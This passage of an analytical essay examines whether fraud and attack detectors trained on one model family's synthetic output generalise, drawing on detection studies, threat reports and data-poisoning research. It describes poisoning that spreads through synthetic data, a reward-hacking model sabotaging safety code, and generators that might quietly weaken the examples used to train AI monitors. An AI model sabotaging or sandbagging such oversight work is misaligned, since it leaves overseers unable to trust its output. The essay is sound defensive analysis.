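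Dingeto and Leeney argue that the detector recognises the content of an attack, not the style of the model that wrote it. But they also say that a small classifier is enough because the attacks share surface features, such as fake audit-log labels and invented web domains with names that suggest compliance departments. Some of these features could come from how Claude models tend to write, but many must also appear in other families' attacks, or the detector would have caught far fewer of them. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that different models give similar answers to the same request.

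When the researchers left out an attack type instead of a model family, recall on the missing type was 82 to 89 percent. An unfamiliar type therefore seems to lower recall about as much as an unfamiliar generator. The imagined team would gain little from buying access to five more models if it asked all of them for the same ten types of fraud.

The researchers also placed the detector in front of three working agents and repeated attacks that had previously succeeded. The success rate fell from 86–88 percent to 10–11 percent. This is a large improvement, but smaller than a recall of 99.2 percent would suggest, especially since Claude Haiku had written the attacks and nobody had rewritten them to get past the detector. The study is good evidence that training on one family's ordinary attacks helps against that family and, to a smaller extent, against others. It doesn't measure shared blind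 spots, because the attacking model had no chance to search for them.

### Changing the generator or the subject

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a simple word-based detector to recognise harmful answers from one language model, then tested it on answers from another. The highest AUROC, 0.95, came from training on answers from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and testing on answers from one with 1.5 billion. Training on the smaller Qwen model's answers and testing on answers from Google's Gemma gave 0.52, which is close to guessing. Swapping those two models gave 0.60.

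These results are weak evidence that detection carries over better within a family. A detector trained on distilgpt2, a much older and unrelated model, still had an AUROC of 0.82 on Gemma's answers. Automatic rules assigned the labels by checking for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like text. A detector could therefore have done well by learning stock refusal phrases, which two Qwen models are likely to share. Gemma and the larger Qwen model also gave few harmful answers, so the detection scores for those models depend on a small number of examples.

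Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, ran a larger experiment on a different task, distinguishing text written by language models from text written by people. They trained detectors on answers by people and ChatGPT, then tested them on answers from five open-weight models whose text was not in the training data. A detector based on RoBERTa had AUROC scores between 0.976 and 0.993 on the new models' answers to questions from the original collection. A detector based on DeBERTa scored only 0.50 to 0.61 on a second collection of questions, whichever model had written the answers. Baidya and colleagues conclude that a change of subject matter harms detection more than a change in which model wrote the text.

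That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of detector. The ELECTRA detector still scored between 0.91 and 0.97 on the second collection. For the BERT detector, the generator mattered more than the collection in some comparisons. It scored 0.969 on Llama 2's answers to the first collection and 0.973 on its answers to the second, but 0.917 on a small Qwen model's answers to the first. The two collections are also fairly similar, because 69 percent of the question-and-answer pairs in the first come from the same kind of Reddit discussion as the second. DeBERTa's failure may therefore be due more to how that detector learned than to the subject.

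Another result from the study bears more directly on model families. The researchers trained simple classifiers on embeddings of each model's text and tested them on the other models. For one type of classifier, these were some of the scores:

| Trained on text by | Tested on text by | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B | 0.992 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.941 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.844 |
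| Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 |

Switching between the two Qwen models, which are different sizes of the same version, gave the highest score of any change of generator. Switching between two versions of Meta's Llama gave the lowest. Each model had supplied only 200 answers per collection, so the exact figures may not mean much, but they still suggest that belonging to the same family doesn't reliably predict how similarly two models write. If the team's detector does well on attacks written by its generator, the team should repeat the test when the developer releases a new version, since fraudsters may switch to it first.

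### Whether models make the same mistakes

Adding generators from other families helps less if those families leave out the same attacks. Two studies from 2025 found that language models often make the same mistakes, although neither covered attacks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests. On one collection of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Some agreement beyond that is to be expected, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest. Models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they had the same developer or a similar design, but the most accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

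*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are, adjusting for their accuracy. It reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A judge closely related to the generator may therefore prefer attacks that it would have written itself, which is a good reason to choose a judge from a different family.

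Neither study shows which attacks a detector will miss. A multiple-choice test makes a model pick an answer, but a detector's blind spots come from attacks that nobody asked the generator for or that it did not write. Two models could make the same mistakes about chemistry and still write different invoice frauds. Also, if several generators supply the training data, a type of attack is missing only if all of them leave it out.

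The benefit of using several generators therefore depends on how much their omissions overlap. Suppose each of three generators leaves out a fifth of all attack types. The combined set lacks 0.8 percent of the types (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if the omissions are independent, and 20 percent if all three leave out the same ones. The studies of correlated errors suggest that 0.8 percent is too optimistic, but they don't show where in this range real generators fall. The team could find out by counting the types that each generator supplies.

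### Which models attackers use

The team could choose its generators more easily if it knew which models criminals use. Reports from AI companies provide some of this information, and they describe attackers using several model families.

Attackers used Anthropic's models in many of the known cases. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes spies who used Claude Code for 80 to 90 percent of their tactical work. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and fraud. The misuse involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, while the more powerful Fable and Mythos-class models appeared in only one case.

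Attackers use Google's models too. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined several pieces of malware that call Gemini while running. One of them, PROMPTSPY, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, to help it control an infected Android phone. The group also found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It believes they developed the exploit with AI, though probably not with Gemini, and does not say which model they used.

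These cases suggest that attackers often use small or mid-range models. If a team generates all its training data with the best model it can get, the data may not resemble the attackers' emails, even when both come from the same model family. Adding emails from the family's smaller models would be cheap.

Some attackers switch between model families within one operation. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), which summarises a Google report from September, describes a spying group linked to China that used a switching tool to send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, including requests for targeted phishing messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) also describes people who used ChatGPT alongside other companies' models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026)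 reports that Google found a server with an attack program connected to several frontier models and several local ones.

Open-weight models are harder to trace. Google reported that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used malware that requested commands from a model through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts such models. Sellers of criminal products can also mislead buyers about which model they are using. In February 2026, Google reported that the sellers of one such product, Xanthorox, claimed it was an independent model, but it ran on jailbroken commercial ones. A defender who trained a detector on Xanthorox's output might wrongly believe that this added a new model family to the training data.

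Criminals who can't get accounts in the usual way can buy stolen ones. According to SecurityBrief US, Google found that average underground prices for such accounts, including ones for Gemini and Claude, more than doubled in 2026. Help Net Security describes underground shops that resell access stolen from companies' cloud accounts. This demand suggests that many criminals prefer commercial models to the free ones they could run themselves.

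None of this supports a figure such as the 70 percent in the worked example. Each company sees mainly the misuse of its own models, and a fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home may leave no trace with any company. The reports also cover malware and break-ins more than the wording of fraudulent emails. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reports that up to 54 percent of recipients click on phishing emails when attackers use AI, compared with about 12 percent for traditional campaigns, but it doesn't name the models used. The team can reasonably assume it will face several model families, but it can't calculate how much of its traffic comes from each.

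### When the generator is the adversary

Both sides can use the generator as a tool, but it could also work against the team if someone has tampered with it or if the model has learned to sabotage this kind of work.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data to make the model produce something the attacker wants. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted content spreads to a second model that trains on synthetic examples written by the first. With ordinary poisoning, less than 0.1 percent of the synthetic examples contained the planted content, even when the first model had learned it well.

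The researchers attribute this to the requests people use to generate synthetic data. Ordinary poisoning affects a model's answers on one topic, and in the collections of requests they examined, at most 0.24 percent were about the poisoned topic. But all 20,000 of the imagined team's requests are about payment fraud, so if someone had poisoned the generator on that topic, every request could produce planted content. The reassuring result therefore doesn't apply to a team that generates only one kind of attack.

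Liang and colleagues also designed a form of poisoning that spreads through unrelated requests. They hid the planted text inside ordinary training examples, at points where it was likely to reappear in later answers. Much more of it then reached the synthetic data, and the second model was affected about as badly as the first.

These experiments trained language models, but planted text could plausibly affect a small detector too. If a phrase appeared only in the generator's harmless emails, the detector might learn to treat it as a sign of safety, and the fraudster could then include it in every attack. The team can look for phrases that are common in one class of one generator's output and rare everywhere else. The risk is probably greatest when the team doesn't know who altered a model or what data they used. A team might still choose such a model because it never refuses.

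A model can also learn to sabotage work without anyone planning it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, gives an example. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code from their safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

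The researchers chose tasks on which they knew cheating would work, so 12 percent is not an estimate for commercial models. The experiment also concerned code, not examples of attacks. But a team may well ask a model to write the code that filters and labels its synthetic data, and a small deliberate error there could remove a whole type of attack. A model could get the same result by deliberately writing weak examples of one type, which would look much like the effect of a refusal or a lack of knowledge. Counting and reading examples of each type would help whether the cause is sabotage, refusal or lack of knowledge, as long as a person or an unrelated model does the checking.

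A model has no obvious reason to protect invoice fraud. The danger is more serious for detectors that monitor AI systems, such as those for jailbreaks or misbehaving agents, because a model may be writing the examples that developers will use to catch models like itself. Using a generator from another company reduces this risk, and so does using a test set that no model wrote.

### Testing the remedies

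The simplest response to an attacker who can choose a model is to train the detector on data from several families. In the first worked example, suppose the team replaces some of its generated emails with emails from a second family. The detector now misses 2 percent of attacks from the original family and 4 percent of the rest. The average miss rate falls from 4.3 to 2.6 percent, and the worst case from 12 to 4 percent. The team accepts slightly worse results on the original family because an attacker can no longer gain much by switching.

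These numbers are also invented, and *AgentRedBench* doesn't report results for training data that includes attacks written by GPT or Gemini. Ant Group took this approach much further, using 74 generators. Most teams would probably spend their money better on three or four models from different developers than on ten from a single developer.

Real attacks show what criminals have done, whichever model they used, so they can include frauds that nobody thought to request. They also make the detector harder to imitate. But they arrive late, often after someone has lost money, and the team can seldom tell which model wrote them. With 50 real frauds, the team can't measure a separate miss rate for each model family. It would need synthetic attacks to compare families and real ones to check that the overall result is believable.

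The third remedy is to use signals that don't depend on wording. Unit 42 showed why this can be necessary with a web page that contains no malicious code when it arrives, so a detector that reads it before it runs finds nothing malicious. Once someone opens the page, it requests pieces of code from a commercial language model and assembles them into a fake login page. The code does the same thing at each visit but is written differently, so a detector that looks for familiar code encounters a new version every time.

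Unit 42 recommends watching what the page does in the browser. Its parent company sells software for this, and the researchers built the attack themselves as a demonstration. The reasoning is still sound, because a language model can change the wording of an attack with little effort, but the fake page has to collect a password and send it somewhere.

In the imagined team's fraud, the money has to reach the criminals' account. The company's payment software can compare the account number with the one on record for the supplier, and the result is the same whichever model wrote the email. The check also works if the fraudsters have taken over the supplier's real email account, which would defeat a check on the sender. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so someone will still have to phone them to confirm a new account number.

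If the text detector misses 12 percent of attacks and the account check misses 10 percent, and the two fail independently, only 1.2 percent of attacks get past both. But fraudsters who learn about the account check can ask employees to buy gift cards instead of making bank transfers. The account check then catches nothing, and the miss rate rises to 12 percent, or higher if the text detector was never trained on gift card fraud.
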